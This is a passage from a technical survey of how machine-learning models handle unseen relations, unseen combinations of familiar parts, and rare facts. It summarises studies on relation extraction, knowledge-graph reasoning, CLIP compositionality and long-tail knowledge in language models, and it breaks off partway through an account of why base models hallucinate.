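A new relation, like a new class, needs some link to what the system already knows, such as a description in words. Levy, Seo and colleagues (2017), in *Zero-Shot Relation Extraction via Reading Comprehension*, turned each relation into questions. "Educated at", for example, became "Where did X graduate from?" and "What is X's alma mater?" Given "Where did Turing graduate from?" and the sentence "Turing obtained his PhD from Princeton", the model should pick out "Princeton". A user can add a relation after training just by writing a question for it.

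The model must also recognise when a sentence holds no answer. It gives each word one score as the possible start of the answer and another as its possible end, then adds a learned constant $b$ to both lists to represent "no answer". A softmax over each list gives probabilities, and the model compares

$$P(\text{words } i \text{ to } j) = p^{\text{start}}_i\, p^{\text{end}}_j \qquad \text{with} \qquad P(\text{no answer}) = p^{\text{start}}_{\varnothing}\, p^{\text{end}}_{\varnothing}.$$

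If "Princeton" scores 3 in both lists, the other five words score 0 and $b = 1$, then "Princeton" has a probability of 52% and "no answer" has 1%. If "Princeton" scored 0.5 in both lists instead, its probability would be 3% and that of "no answer" would be 8%, so the model would return nothing. The constant $b$ therefore acts as a learned threshold on the raw scores, a threshold that a softmax over the words alone would lack.

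Levy and colleagues collected 1,192 question templates for 120 relations and ran separate tests for new entities and new relations. In the test of new relations, they trained on 84 relations and tested on 24 others, and they repeated this for ten different splits. Half of the test items had no answer. The F1 scores were:

| What the model receives | Unseen entities | Unseen relations |
|---|---|---|
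| An arbitrary code for the relation | 90.3 | 4.3 |
| The relation's name | 89.6 | 33.4 |
| A question, with one wording per relation in training | 75.8 | 33.9 |
| A question, with several wordings per relation in training | 89.4 | 39.6 |
| Three questions for each test item, keeping the most confident answer | 89.8 | 41.1 |
| (Picking a named entity at random) | 14.9 | 12.2 |

The top row shows that a model's score on unseen entities is a poor guide to its score on unseen relations. A code such as "R17" is enough for a relation that the model has trained on, but the code for a new relation gives the model no information. Replacing the code with the relation's name, or with questions in several wordings, hardly changes the score on unseen entities but raises the score on unseen relations by 29 points or more. Training on only one wording per relation brings a similar gain on unseen relations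 but lowers the score on unseen entities by more than 14 points.

New wordings of a known relation were much easier than unseen relations. When Levy and colleagues held back one question template per relation, the F1 score was 83.1 on the unseen wordings and 86.6 on wordings from training. On unseen relations, even the best version found only 37% of the answers, and more than half of the answers it returned were wrong.

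Later systems improved on this by matching text to relation names, much as CLIP matches pictures to class names. Boylan, Hokamp and Ghalandari (2025), in *GLiREL*, feed a list of relation names and a text into one network. The network produces a vector $q_t$ for each relation $t$ and a vector $\kappa_{uv}$ for each pair of entities $u$ and $v$ in the text. The probability that the pair has the relation is

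$$\sigma(\kappa_{uv}^\top q_t), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Boylan and colleagues tested the system on two datasets with 5, 10 or 15 randomly chosen relations left out of training. They also ran GPT-4o, a general-purpose language model from OpenAI, on the same task. The F1 scores, averaged over relations, were:

| | FewRel: 5 unseen | 10 | 15 | Wiki-ZSL: 5 unseen | 10 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
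| GLiREL, trained on the dataset only | 81.2 | 80.1 | 70.4 | 62.8 | 68.9 | 60.9 |
| GLiREL, with extra pretraining | 94.2 | 87.6 | 84.5 | 83.3 | 83.7 | 73.9 |
| GPT-4o | 89.2 | 66.2 | 70.7 | 80.0 | 68.4 | 41.6 |

The extra pretraining accounts for much of GLiREL's success. It used 63,493 web texts in which another language model had given the relation between every pair of entities a free-form label. Training on a wide range of relations makes it more likely that a new one resembles one from training. Boylan and colleagues removed the labels that also appeared in the benchmarks, but some of the "unseen" relations may still have been in the pretraining data under synonymous labels.

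These scores are not comparable with the 2017 scores. GLiREL receives both entities and chooses a relation, whereas the older model had to find the second entity and detect when it was missing. Scores on Wiki-ZSL also have a ceiling, because the dataset's labels come from a database and the text doesn't always support them. In one example, the label gives Memphis as Jim Dickinson's place of death, but the sentence says only that a band recorded with him there.

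A description of a relation still helps a model less than training examples do. In *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* (June 2026), Christou and Tsoumakas compared small models they had fine-tuned on seven general-purpose datasets with two much larger models given only instructions and a list of allowed relation names. A fine-tuned model with half a billion parameters had an average F1 of 82.8, compared with 69.3 for GPT-5.4 and 66.2 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The small model had trained on these relations, so its score doesn't measure how well it handles unseen ones.

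The lead over GPT-5.4 was 7 points on a dataset with 5 relations (99.3 against 92.6) and 22 points on one with 268 (90.1 against 68.4). When the list of relations is long, several may fit a sentence, and a model can learn which one the dataset's labellers preferred only from examples. The comparison may also understate what the larger models can do, because GPT-5.4 ran without extended reasoning and an answer counted as wrong unless it matched the expected label exactly.

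### Using only the structure of a graph

Descriptions don't help when a graph's relation names are codes or are in a language the model hasn't learned. *Towards Foundation Models for Knowledge Graph Reasoning* (Galkin, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) introduces ULTRA, a system that ignores names. It uses the fact that relations with different meanings can occupy the same position in their graphs. In an example from *Graphlets as Building Blocks for Structural Vocabulary in Knowledge Graph Foundation Models*, "son of" in a family graph corresponds to "mentor of" in a graph of scholars.

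Suppose ULTRA has never seen a graph about a zoo, and this one contains five facts:

- Kim *feeds* Leo.
- Leo *lives in* the Lion House.
- Kim *works in* the Lion House.
- Sam *feeds* Zara.
- Zara *lives in* the Paddock.

The query is (Sam, *works in*, ?). A person would probably guess the Paddock, because Kim works where the animal she feeds lives.

ULTRA first builds a second graph, the relation graph, in which each relation is a node. Two relations are linked if they share an entity, and the kind of link depends on whether that entity is at the start or the end of each fact. (Papers call the start of a fact its head and the end its tail, which has nothing to do with the head and tail of a distribution.) The four kinds of link all occur in the zoo:

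| Kind of link | Relations | Shared entities |
|---|---|---|
| End to start | *feeds* to *lives in* | Leo, Zara |
| Start to end | *lives in* to *feeds* | Leo, Zara |
| Start to start | *feeds* and *works in* | Kim |
| End to end | *lives in* and *works in* | Lion House |

The table leaves out links from a relation to itself and the reversed copy that ULTRA adds for every relation.

Next, ULTRA marks the query relation. It gives *works in* a vector of ones and gives every other relation a vector of zeros. Each relation then repeatedly updates its vector from those of its neighbours:

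$$h_r \leftarrow \text{Update}\Big(h_r,\; \sum_{s,\,\ell} h_s \odot e_\ell\Big).$$

The sum runs over every relation $s$ with a link of kind $\ell$ to $r$, and $e_\ell$ is a learned vector for that kind of link. The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. Multiplying by ones changes nothing, so in the first round *feeds* receives the vector for "start to start" and *lives in* receives the one for "end to end". Each relation's vector now describes its position relative to the query: *feeds* starts where *works in* starts, and *lives in* ends where *works in* ends.

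To score the answers, ULTRA returns to the original graph. It gives Sam the vector of the query relation and every other entity a vector of zeros, then passes messages along the facts. In the first round, Zara receives a message that combines Sam's vector with the vector of *feeds*. In the second, the Paddock receives a message that combines Zara's vector with the vector of *lives in*. The Lion House receives nothing because no path leads to it from Sam.

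A small network turns each entity's final vector into a score. The Paddock gets the highest score if ULTRA learned in pretraining that this kind of path usually accompanies the query relation. ULTRA could learn the same pattern from a graph about books, because an author who wrote a horror novel works in the horror genre.

For ULTRA to handle a new relation, the test graph must still contain a few facts that use it. The relation is "unseen" only in the sense that it was absent from pretraining. Without the fact that Kim works in the Lion House, *works in* would have no links to other relations, and ULTRA could infer nothing from its position.

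### Results on 57 graphs

Galkin and colleagues pretrained ULTRA on three graphs and tested it on 54 others. They measured performance by mean reciprocal rank, the average of 1 divided by the rank of the correct answer. If the correct answers to three queries rank first, second and tenth, the score is $(1 + 0.5 + 0.1)/3 = 0.53$. They also trained a separate copy of ULTRA from scratch on each graph for comparison:

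| What the test graph adds to its own training graph | Graphs | Trained from scratch | Pretrained, no further training | Pretrained, then fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New entities and relations | 23 | 0.392 | 0.345 | 0.397 |
| New entities | 18 | 0.402 | 0.431 | 0.442 |
| Nothing | 13 | 0.384 | 0.312 | 0.379 |
| All | 54 | 0.393 | 0.366 | 0.408 |

One pretrained model with only 177,000 parameters came close to 54 separately trained ones. On the 40 graphs with comparable published results, it scored 0.395 without further training, while the best earlier models, each trained on its own graph, averaged 0.344. Treating all kinds of link in the relation graph alike lowered the pretrained model's average over the 54 graphs from 0.366 to 0.316, and also leaving the query unmarked lowered it to 0.20 or less.

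Performance levelled off after three pretraining graphs. Galkin and colleagues suspect this is because the model is so small. The *Graphlets* paper instead gives ULTRA more kinds of link. For example, it distinguishes paths whose ends are also directly connected from paths whose ends are not. The paper reports better results than earlier models on 51 graphs.

### Overlap between pretraining and test graphs

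In October 2026, Xu objected that many of the test relations in such experiments are not new. ULTRA's pretraining graphs include FB15k-237 and WN18RR, and researchers made many of the standard test graphs from parts of those two. A test graph can therefore share nothing with its official training graph and still consist almost entirely of pretraining material.

Xu measured the overlap for GraphOracle, a later model whose pretraining data also includes both graphs. The pretraining data included all of the test relations and 95.8% of the test entities in FB-100, which was designed to contain only unseen relations. It also included between 71% and 84% of the entities in the four test graphs cut from WN18RR.

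ULTRA's results fit the objection. Eight of the 18 graphs in the "new entities" row come from FB15k-237 or WN18RR, and this is the only row in which pretraining alone beat training from scratch. ULTRA's two largest gains over published models were on FB-25 and FB-50, where it scored almost three times as high as they did, and both of these graphs also come from FB15k-237. ULTRA could have learned patterns peculiar to graphs from these sources, which would help less on a graph from another source, even though it can't look up a remembered fact by name because it stores nothing about individual entities or relations.

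A stricter test trains each model only on the official training graph. On two sets whose training and test graphs share no entities or relations, the mean reciprocal ranks were:

| Model | FB-100 | NL-100 |
|---|---|---|
| NBFNet | 0.072 | 0.096 |
| InGram | 0.223 | 0.309 |
| GraphOracle, retrained | 0.377 | 0.247 |
| QORH | 0.456 | 0.462 |

NBFNet, which ULTRA adapts for scoring answers, has no relation graph when used alone and can't represent new relations properly. The other three build a graph of relations, and all do far better. Structure can therefore support generalisation to relations that really are unseen. The table doesn't show how much the overlap helped GraphOracle, because retraining also removed all the other graphs it normally learns from. Xu did not retrain ULTRA.

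QORH, Xu's own method, addresses a weakness of relation graphs, which record only pairs of relations. Such a graph can link A to B and B to C even when no path in the original data follows A, B and C in order. QORH therefore also records complete paths and counts how often each one accompanies the query relation. In the zoo example, the path "*feeds*, then *lives in*" connects Kim with the Lion House and Sam with the Paddock. Only one of these pairs is also known to have the relation *works in*, so the rule that the path implies *works in* has a confidence of 1/2. (In practice, QORH would ignore this rule because it requires at least two supporting pairs.) Despite using complete paths, QORH scored only 0.181 on WK-100, a third set with no shared entities or relations.

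### Teaching a model a new relation

A developer can also teach a language model a new relation from examples and hope that the model extends it to other cases. Mehri and Schütze (October 2026) studied when this works in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*. They took a relation that the model already knew, such as the continent of a place, and replaced each answer with an arbitrary word, such as "crab" for Europe and "zebra" for Asia. They fine-tuned the model on examples such as Paris and "crab", describing the words as emblems in a novel and never mentioning continents. They then tested whether the model would give "crab" for Munich, which was not in the fine-tuning examples.

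All 11 models, with between 2 billion and 27 billion parameters, learned the taught examples perfectly. How well they did on the held-out ones varied greatly across the 70 relations. The obvious explanation would be that the model knows some of the original relations better than others. But Mehri and Schütze found a better predictor in how easily a simple classifier could read the original answer from the model's internal vector for the subject. They reduced the vector for "Paris" to 16 numbers, $z$, before any fine-tuning, and trained a classifier of the form

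$$\text{softmax}(Wz + b)$$

to predict the continent. A relation scores well if this classifier is accurate on subjects that it hasn't seen, which means that places on the same continent must lie in a similar region of the model's internal space.

Within each model, this score correlated with accuracy on held-out subjects at 0.87 to 0.92, while the model's accuracy on the original relation correlated at only 0.63 to 0.74. The classifier's advantage remained after adjustment for the number of answers, the number of examples and how often the subjects appear in text. A model can therefore correctly place Paris and Munich in Europe and still fail to use this fact when it learns something new.

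The model's mistakes support the same conclusion. If "zebra" is the new word for Asia and the model answers "zebra" for Munich, the mistake corresponds to Asia. Across all relations, 21.5% of mistakes corresponded to one of the classifier's three most likely answers, compared with 8.8% when the wrong answers were shuffled. For the model's own three most likely answers to the original question, the figure was 11.5%, compared with 7.3% after shuffling. This suggests that fine-tuning attaches the new word to a region of the model's internal space, and that any subject in that region then gets the same word. The evidence is correlational, though, because nobody changed how readable a relation was and then repeated the fine-tuning.

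### Why relations close to known ones transfer best

A model must handle a relation it never saw in training with what it learned from other relations. The more the new relation has in common with them, the more of that learning applies. Levy and colleagues looked for what the relations had in common in 60 test items that had answers. The answer to "When was *The Snow Hawk* released?" is a date, as it is for many relations in training. "What voice type does Étienne Lainez have?" is harder, because the model must know that "tenor" is a voice type, which it would not have learned from any other relation. Accuracy was 73% on items where the main clue was a common type of answer and 18% where it was a type specific to the relation, although each figure is based on only about 15 items.

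A model can also apply what it has learned about wording to new relations. For example, a sentence may say that someone "founded" a factory when the question asks who "started" it. The model began with word vectors learned from a large body of text, in which words with related meanings tend to have similar vectors, and this probably helped it match the two. "Beneath" and "under" have related meanings and take the same type of answer, so a model that has learned "under" and takes relation names as input should handle "beneath" easily.

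Mehri and Schütze's experiment is an extreme case, since the new relation sorts the subjects into the same groups as an old one and changes only the labels. For ULTRA, the closeness that matters is structural. A pattern learned from one of "son of" and "mentor of" can apply to the other, even though they mean different things. None of these studies measured how similar each new relation was to its nearest known one, so the evidence that transfer depends on closeness is indirect.

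A model can also make errors when a sentence contains the right type of answer for the wrong relation. Levy and colleagues give the example of asking who John McCain is married to when the sentence says only that he chose Sarah Palin as his running mate. Their model wrongly returned an answer for 2 of 14 such items, compared with 1 of 26 items without a misleading name.

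## Unseen combinations of familiar parts

A system may recognise every object and action in a scene even if they never appeared together in its training data. This is common, because the number of combinations grows much faster than the number of parts. With 1,000 objects and 100 actions, there are 1,100 parts to learn but 100,000 pairs. Adding a second object, as in "lion chasing zebra", gives 100 million combinations, and a million captions describing one combination each could cover at most 1% of them.

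Rare parts make the problem worse, because their frequencies multiply. If the objects and actions each followed Zipf's law and combined at random, the rarest object would appear about 13 times in 100,000 captions and the rarest action about 190 times. About three quarters of the possible pairs would not appear at all, and the rarest object and action would occur together only once in every 3.9 million captions.

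Large datasets lack some plausible combinations of familiar parts, as well as many that make no sense. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) checked which nouns and adjectives occur together in LAION-400M, a public set of 400 million web pictures with captions. Most possible pairs never appeared, and plausible pairs such as "tiny seat" and "melted apple" were rare or absent.

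### Pair statistics and CLIP's accuracy

Models like CLIP do worse on concepts that are rare in their pretraining data, so a low score on a rare pair may only reflect its rare parts. Pointwise mutual information, or PMI, separates the two effects. It compares how often two words occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

$$\text{PMI}(a,b) = \log \frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}.$$

If two words each appear in one caption in 1,000, they would appear together by chance in one caption in a million. Their pointwise mutual information (PMI) is $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$ if they actually appear together in ten captions per million, and $-2.3$ if they appear together in one caption per ten million.

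In *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, Qu and Xie calculated the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of pairs drawn from 21,718 words in LAION-400M's captions. PMI measures how much more often two words appear together than they would by chance. They chose 200,000 pairs, each made up of an ImageNet class and another visible thing. A language model wrote a caption for each pair, an image generator made a picture from the caption, and a CLIP model trained on LAION-400M was asked to identify the ImageNet class. PMI and accuracy had a correlation of 0.97. Accuracy was 14 points lower on the 5% of images with the lowest PMI than on the 5% with the highest. CLIP is therefore worse at recognising a broom, for example, when the image also contains something that captions rarely mention with brooms.

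Image generators also learn from web data, so this one may have drawn unusual pairs badly. To check, Qu and Xie pasted small generated pictures of a second object onto real ImageNet photographs. The correlation was lower, at 0.75, but a 10-point gap remained, so bad drawings of the main object can't be the whole explanation.

Model size made little difference to the gap on the generated images, which was 14.8 points for the smallest of four CLIP models and 13.4 for the largest. Fine-tuning on edited photographs cut the gap on other edited photographs to 1 point but did little to reduce it on the generated images. The model may have learned to ignore pasted objects without getting better at unusual pairs in general.

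### Verbs and nouns in kitchen videos

In *Better Retrieval, Not Better Binding* (November 2026), Guo and Wray studied pairs of verbs and nouns, such as "cut onion". They used EgoVLPv2, a model that matches descriptions to videos filmed from the camera wearer's point of view. They counted the verbs, nouns and pairs in its pretraining data, then tested it on kitchen videos without further training. The scores below are mean average precision (mAP) for finding videos from a description. mAP runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when relevant videos rank nearer the top.

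| Description | Queries | mAP |
|---|---|---|
| Pair seen in pretraining | 8,648 | 24.30 |
| Both words seen, but never as a pair | 713 | 14.92 |
| Verb or noun never seen | 307 | 14.98 |

The model did no better on unseen pairs of familiar words than on descriptions with an unseen word. However, this comparison doesn't adjust for how common each verb and noun is. Unseen pairs probably contain rarer words on average, which may explain part of the drop.

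Guo and Wray adjusted for verb and noun frequency among the seen pairs and found that a tenfold increase in pair frequency was associated with about 7 more points of mAP. But all three frequencies together explained only 9.4% of the variation in mAP between pairs, up from 1.8% for verb and noun frequency alone. Across four measures of retrieval, adding pair frequency explained a further 1.3% to 13.1% of the variation.

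Qu and Xie's correlation of 0.97 is compatible with this because it must describe the average accuracy of groups of images with similar PMI, and averaging removes most of the other differences between images. For single images, the correlation would probably be below 0.1, because CLIP either names an object correctly or doesn't, and a 14-point accuracy gap between the PMI extremes leaves most of those individual results unexplained. Guo and Wray calculated their correlations over individual pairs, and the strongest was 0.43.

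The two studies therefore agree that unusual pairings noticeably lower average performance, even when each part is familiar, but that pair statistics poorly predict whether a model will fail on a particular pair. A developer could use these statistics to estimate accuracy over thousands of unusual pairs, but not to identify which pairs the model will get wrong.

A third study seems to suggest that unseen combinations hardly matter. Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, tested CLIP on photographs and captions whose objects had never all appeared together in pretraining. CLIP matched them almost as well as those with known combinations. Its success depended on how often it had seen each object separately, which they summarised by the geometric mean

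$$f_{\text{avg}} = \big(f(o_1)\, f(o_2) \cdots f(o_n)\big)^{1/n}.$$

If one object is seen a million times and another 100 times, the geometric mean of their counts is 10,000, so one rare object greatly lowers the mean.

This test was easier in two ways. A caption with four objects counted as a new combination even if every pair among them was familiar. In the main results, a match also counted as correct if it appeared anywhere in the model's top ten, which a model can often achieve by recognising only some of the objects.

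Another weakness of retrieval scores is that a model can do well without connecting the right verb to the right noun. The kitchen benchmark scores verbs and nouns separately, so a video of someone washing an onion counts as half correct for "cut onion". Guo and Wray therefore also compared each correct description with one that had the wrong noun ("cut tomato") and one that had the wrong verb ("wash onion"). On average, the correct description scored 0.222 higher in similarity than the one with the wrong noun, but only 0.092 higher than the one with the wrong verb. For more frequent pairs, the margin over the wrong noun was larger, but the margin over the wrong verb was slightly smaller.

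Another version of the model was trained to adjust each description's score according to how often its words and their pairing occurred in pretraining. In finding descriptions for videos, this raised mAP from 32.91 to 33.70 overall but lowered it from 26.14 to 24.51 on unseen pairs. The leads over wrong nouns and verbs barely changed. Favouring familiar pairs can therefore raise a model's overall score while making it worse at unseen ones.

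### Memorised parts in new combinations

Feldman's theorem justifies memorising a singleton because similar inputs may appear later. Zhou and colleagues show that memorising a rare part can also help with combinations unlike anything in the training data. Their theory uses a linear model, in which the label is a sum of contributions from the features present:

$$y = \sum_i \beta_i x_i + \text{noise}.$$

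Here $x_i$ is zero unless feature $i$ is present, and the model has to learn the weights $\beta_i$.

Shopping bills work the same way. Suppose many bills show that bread costs 2 and milk costs 1. One bill for bread, milk and saffron comes to 11, so saffron costs 8. Another, for bread and a truffle, comes to 22, so the truffle costs 20. Saffron and a truffle together should then cost 28, even though no bill has listed both.

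The theorem says, informally, that if a test example contains $t$ features that each appeared exactly once in training, the expected squared error is at most about

$$\sigma^2 t,$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise in the labels. (The full version has some smaller terms and a logarithmic factor.) Each memorised weight includes the noise from its one training example, so every extra rare feature adds about $\sigma^2$ to the error.

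The proof relies on most training examples having at most one rare feature. If saffron and the truffle had appeared only once, on the same bill, the data would give only their combined price of 28, and the training method would split it evenly, pricing each at 14. The theorem therefore requires rare features to be scarce. With noisy labels, it assumes that frequencies fall faster than $1/k^2$, whereas under Zipf's law they fall as $1/k$. In simulations, errors were higher when frequencies fell as slowly as under Zipf's law.

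Zhou and colleagues then tested neural networks on sums of three handwritten digits. The 32,000 training examples contained 77,435 zeros but only 955 eights, and the number of nines varied between experiments. Every test example included a nine, in handwriting the network had not seen, and most of the combinations were new. Three of the networks processed each digit separately before combining the results, and these did well. A fourth took all three digits at once, stacked like the colour channels of one picture, and did much worse.

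A second experiment used even rarer parts. Zhou and colleagues took ten characters from Omniglot, a collection of handwritten alphabets, and gave them the values 0 to 9. One picture of each character appeared in training, exactly once. The test examples each contained two of these ten pictures, a pairing that never occurred in training:

| Network | Test loss with memorisation | Test loss with strong weight decay |
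|---|---|---|
| Separate digits, results added | 0.18 | 2.87 |
| Separate digits, linear layer | 0.17 | 1.55 |
| Separate digits, small network | 0.14 | 0.64 |
| All three digits at once | 23–24 | 23–24 |

If the loss is squared error, as in the theory, a loss of 0.18 means a typical error of about 0.4 in the sum, and a loss of 23 means an error of nearly 5. Weight decay, which penalises large weights, kept the networks from fully memorising the training examples. This raised the training loss only slightly but made the separate networks several times worse on the new combinations.

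The reason for the difference between architectures is clearest in the network that adds its results. Its output for pictures $a$, $b$ and $c$ is

$$f(a) + f(b) + f(c),$$

with the same $f$ each time. If it already handles the two ordinary digits beside an Omniglot character, fitting that one example forces $f$ to give the character its correct value. The value then stays the same whatever appears beside it. The network that takes all three pictures at once can fit the same example by memorising the whole triple. Nothing in its structure makes it respond to the character in the same way when the other pictures change.

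These experiments give the separate networks an advantage, because the input is already divided into parts. The Omniglot test also reused the exact pictures from training, so it shows that a network can recombine memorised pictures, but not that it can recognise a new drawing of a character it has seen once.

### Finding the parts in a whole picture

In *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?*, Kapl, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues (2026) tested whether dividing an image into objects helps a model handle unseen combinations of familiar properties. They generated scenes of objects with various shapes, sizes and materials, and kept 20% of the combinations of these properties out of training. They trained networks to answer questions about the scenes. Some networks received 256 vectors from DINOv2, a general image encoder, while others received seven vectors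 that another model had formed by grouping DINOv2's output into objects.

Accuracy on unseen combinations in one set of scenes was:

| Training data | Small network: ungrouped | Grouped by object | Larger network: ungrouped | Grouped by object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most combinations | 69.5% | 76.5% | 85.4% | 82.5% |
| Fewer | 58.8% | 71.1% | 70.3% | 73.3% |
| Fewest | 50.0% | 55.6% | 55.4% | 55.5% |

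Grouping helped the small network at every level, but the larger one did better without it when training covered the most combinations. Separating the parts is therefore useful when data or computing power is limited, but not essential. It isn't sufficient either, because even a network given the true properties of every object did clearly worse on unseen combinations when training covered fewer combinations.

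Variety matters more than volume here. When Uselis and colleagues trained image networks on combinations of two properties, extra pictures of the same combinations didn't improve accuracy on unseen ones, but new combinations did. With enough variety, the networks' features became additive, so that the vector for a red square was roughly a vector for "red" plus a vector for "square". A model with such features can work out an unseen combination from seen ones:

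$$\text{blue square} = \text{red square} - \text{red circle} + \text{blue circle}.$$

Uselis and colleagues prove that if a model's features are exactly additive, two combinations for each value are enough to generalise to the rest. For ten colours and ten shapes, that is 20 of the 100 combinations. Pretrained models such as CLIP did better than chance on unseen combinations but were far from perfect. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) finds that the features of CLIP and SigLIP, a similar family of models, are partly additive, and that this additivity is associated with higher accuracy on unseen combinations.

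### Unseen chains of known relations

In question answering, the parts can be relations that form a chain. For example, "Who directed the films that this actor appeared in?" leads from an actor to films and from the films to their directors. *A Two-Stage Approach towards Generalization in Knowledge Base Question Answering* (Ravishankar, Thai et al., 2022) found that some popular benchmarks hardly tested new chains. Only 2% of test questions in WebQSP had an unseen chain, and none did in the multi-step parts of MetaQA, a set of questions about films, compared with 49% in LC-QuAD 1.0.

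They therefore removed two chains from MetaQA's training questions, actor to film to director and the reverse, but kept other questions that used the same relations. The percentages of questions with a correct top answer were:

| System | Seen chains | Unseen chains |
|---|---|---|
| EmbedKGQA | 99.0% | 50.0% |
| GraftNet, knowledge graph only | 97.9% | 75.2% |
| GraftNet, knowledge graph and text | 99.1% | 95.4% |
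| STaG-QA | 99.9% | 99.7% |

As with the digits, the system that handles the parts separately does best. STaG-QA, designed by Ravishankar and colleagues, first writes a query with a blank for each relation and then fills in the blanks. EmbedKGQA and GraftNet rank the possible answers directly. Only two chains were removed, so the size of each drop may not be typical.

Language models also lose accuracy on new chains of relations. Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on questions about invented people. The model had to combine facts from training with facts in the prompt, and it wrote out its steps. Accuracy was 90.3% on chains from training and 76.3% on new chains of the same relations, but only 18.4% when a chain included a relation that no training question had used.

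Learning the two skills separately was not enough at first. A model trained only on questions that each needed one source of facts scored 28.2% on new chains that needed both. Further training on less than a tenth of the combined questions raised its average accuracy to that of a model trained on all of them.

Questions that require chaining facts are much harder when a model must answer without writing out the steps. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on biographies of 100,000 invented people. The models correctly answered up to 97% of questions about single facts, but only about 1% of two-step questions such as "When was Y's closest friend born?" Adding training text that combined facts about some of the people raised accuracy on new two-step questions about them to up to 76% in the main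 experiments. Accuracy on questions about the other people stayed at 1–2% in all nine formats tested.

Karmim and colleagues suggest that a model must see people in combined contexts before it can answer such questions about them. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (Venuto and Venuto, October 2026) reports an exception in a small model trained on artificial facts. Earlier work had shown that such models find the friend in their lower layers and then look up the friend's birthday in their upper layers. Venuto and Venuto suspected that the upper layers could not retrieve a fact that training had presented only in isolation, so they presented every fact a second time, after a filler symbol that moved it to the position of the second step.

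Accuracy on combinations of the isolated facts rose from near zero to perfect, with no change to the architecture and no training examples that combined those facts. The method worked only when both the isolated facts and the facts that were combined in training appeared in the new format, which probably let the model apply what it had learned from the combined facts to the isolated ones. Karmim and colleagues had changed the format only for the people whose facts they combined, so their experiments did not test this remedy.

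## Rare facts in language models

A language model can work out that 572 is less than 120,523 even if no training text compares them, because one rule covers all such comparisons, but no rule connects a person's name with their birthday. If a little-known person's birthday appears only in an obituary, the model has to memorise it from that one text. If it appears in no training text, a guess has about a 1 in 365 chance of being right. Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, call a birthday an arbitrary fact and a comparison of numbers a systematic one. Shared features and written descriptions can help a system with an unfamiliar animal or relation, but other people's birthdays don't help it work out an unfamiliar person's birthday.

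### Frequency and accuracy

Models are more accurate on facts that appear more often in their training data. In 2023, Kandpal and colleagues counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject of a question and its answer, and found that accuracy rose with the count. Mallen and colleagues found a similar pattern that year with PopQA, a set of about 14,300 questions whose subjects range from obscure to famous.

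Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RPDR*, ran several older models on PopQA without letting them look anything up. They grouped the questions by the frequency of the subject:

| Model | 10 to 100 | 100 to 10,000 | Over 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6 billion parameters) | 11.3% | 14.4% | 18.2% |
| LLaMA-3 (8 billion parameters) | 11.9% | 21.6% | 29.9% |
| GPT-3.5 | 22.7% | 36.4% | 50.3% |

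GPT-3.5 was twice as accurate as GPT-J on the rarest subjects, but its accuracy gap between the rarest and the most frequent subjects was 28 points, compared with 7 for GPT-J. This fits the conclusion of the survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) that larger models and more data mainly improve performance on frequent facts.

Recent models answer far more factual questions correctly than GPT-3.5 did. On AA-Omniscience, a test of specialist knowledge from the firm Artificial Analysis, the best accuracy in the firm's results rose from 57% in April 2026 to 67% in September. Outsiders can't count how often each answer appears in the leading models' training data, so these scores don't show how much models improved on the rarest facts. In one medical study, open models missed about 60% of rare diseases, even when the prompt described the patient's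 relevant symptoms and signs.

Badhe and colleagues list several reasons models lose rare facts. A fact's average effect on training is proportional to its frequency, and later updates from common material can overwrite what a model learned from one document. A model can also often lower its training loss by predicting something generic. For an obscure person born in 18th-century France, "peasant" is a safer prediction than the person's real occupation.

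Another reason on their list is that many systems choose each word of an answer only from the most probable candidates, such as those that together make up 90% of the probability. If wrong dates with a combined probability of 92% rank above the right one, the system can never produce the right one. This probably reduces accuracy only slightly, though, because a system without the cut-off would still give a wrong date at least 92% of the time.

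Frequency can also bias a model's choice between two familiar names. In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (November 2026), Chan, Huang and colleagues trained small models on ordinary text mixed with example comparisons, then asked questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. Brazil is larger, but France appears about three times as often in the text they used. At many points during training, they measured how well the models' choices matched each country's frequency, its position in the question and its true size.

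The models first favoured the more frequent country, a tendency that peaked after about 200 training steps. When example comparisons made up 0.01% of the data or less, the models later settled into favouring either the country that came first or the one that came last. At 0.1%, they began to use the true areas after about 2,500 steps, and at 1%, within the first 1,000.

Favouring the more frequent country is a reasonable rule, because larger countries tend to get more mentions. To test whether frequency caused the early bias, Chan and colleagues selected text in which every country appeared about equally often, and the bias became much weaker. With ordinary text, it faded but never disappeared, and late in training the models were still more accurate when the right answer was the more frequent country. The phases came in the same order in OLMo-2, a family of open models with up to 32 billion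 parameters, although some phases were missing for some tasks and model sizes. None of this requires a country to be rare in absolute terms, since even Luxembourg appears 6.8 million times in OLMo-2's training text.

### Why base models state false facts

A *hallucination* is a plausible but false statement from a language model. Errors in the training data cause some of them, but Kalai and Vempala proved that under some conditions a model must produce them even if every training text is true. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a more general proof about *base models*, which have been trained only to imitate a large body of text.

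The proof compares generating statements with classifying them. Let $V$ be the set of all plausible statements that are true and $E$ the set of those that are false. In the classification test, half the statements come from real text, which is all true, and half are picked at random from $E$. A language model can serve as the classifier because it gives every statement $x$ a probability $\hat p(x)$. It classifies $x$ as true if $\hat p(x) > 1/|E|$ and as false otherwise.

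The model can make two kinds of mistake:

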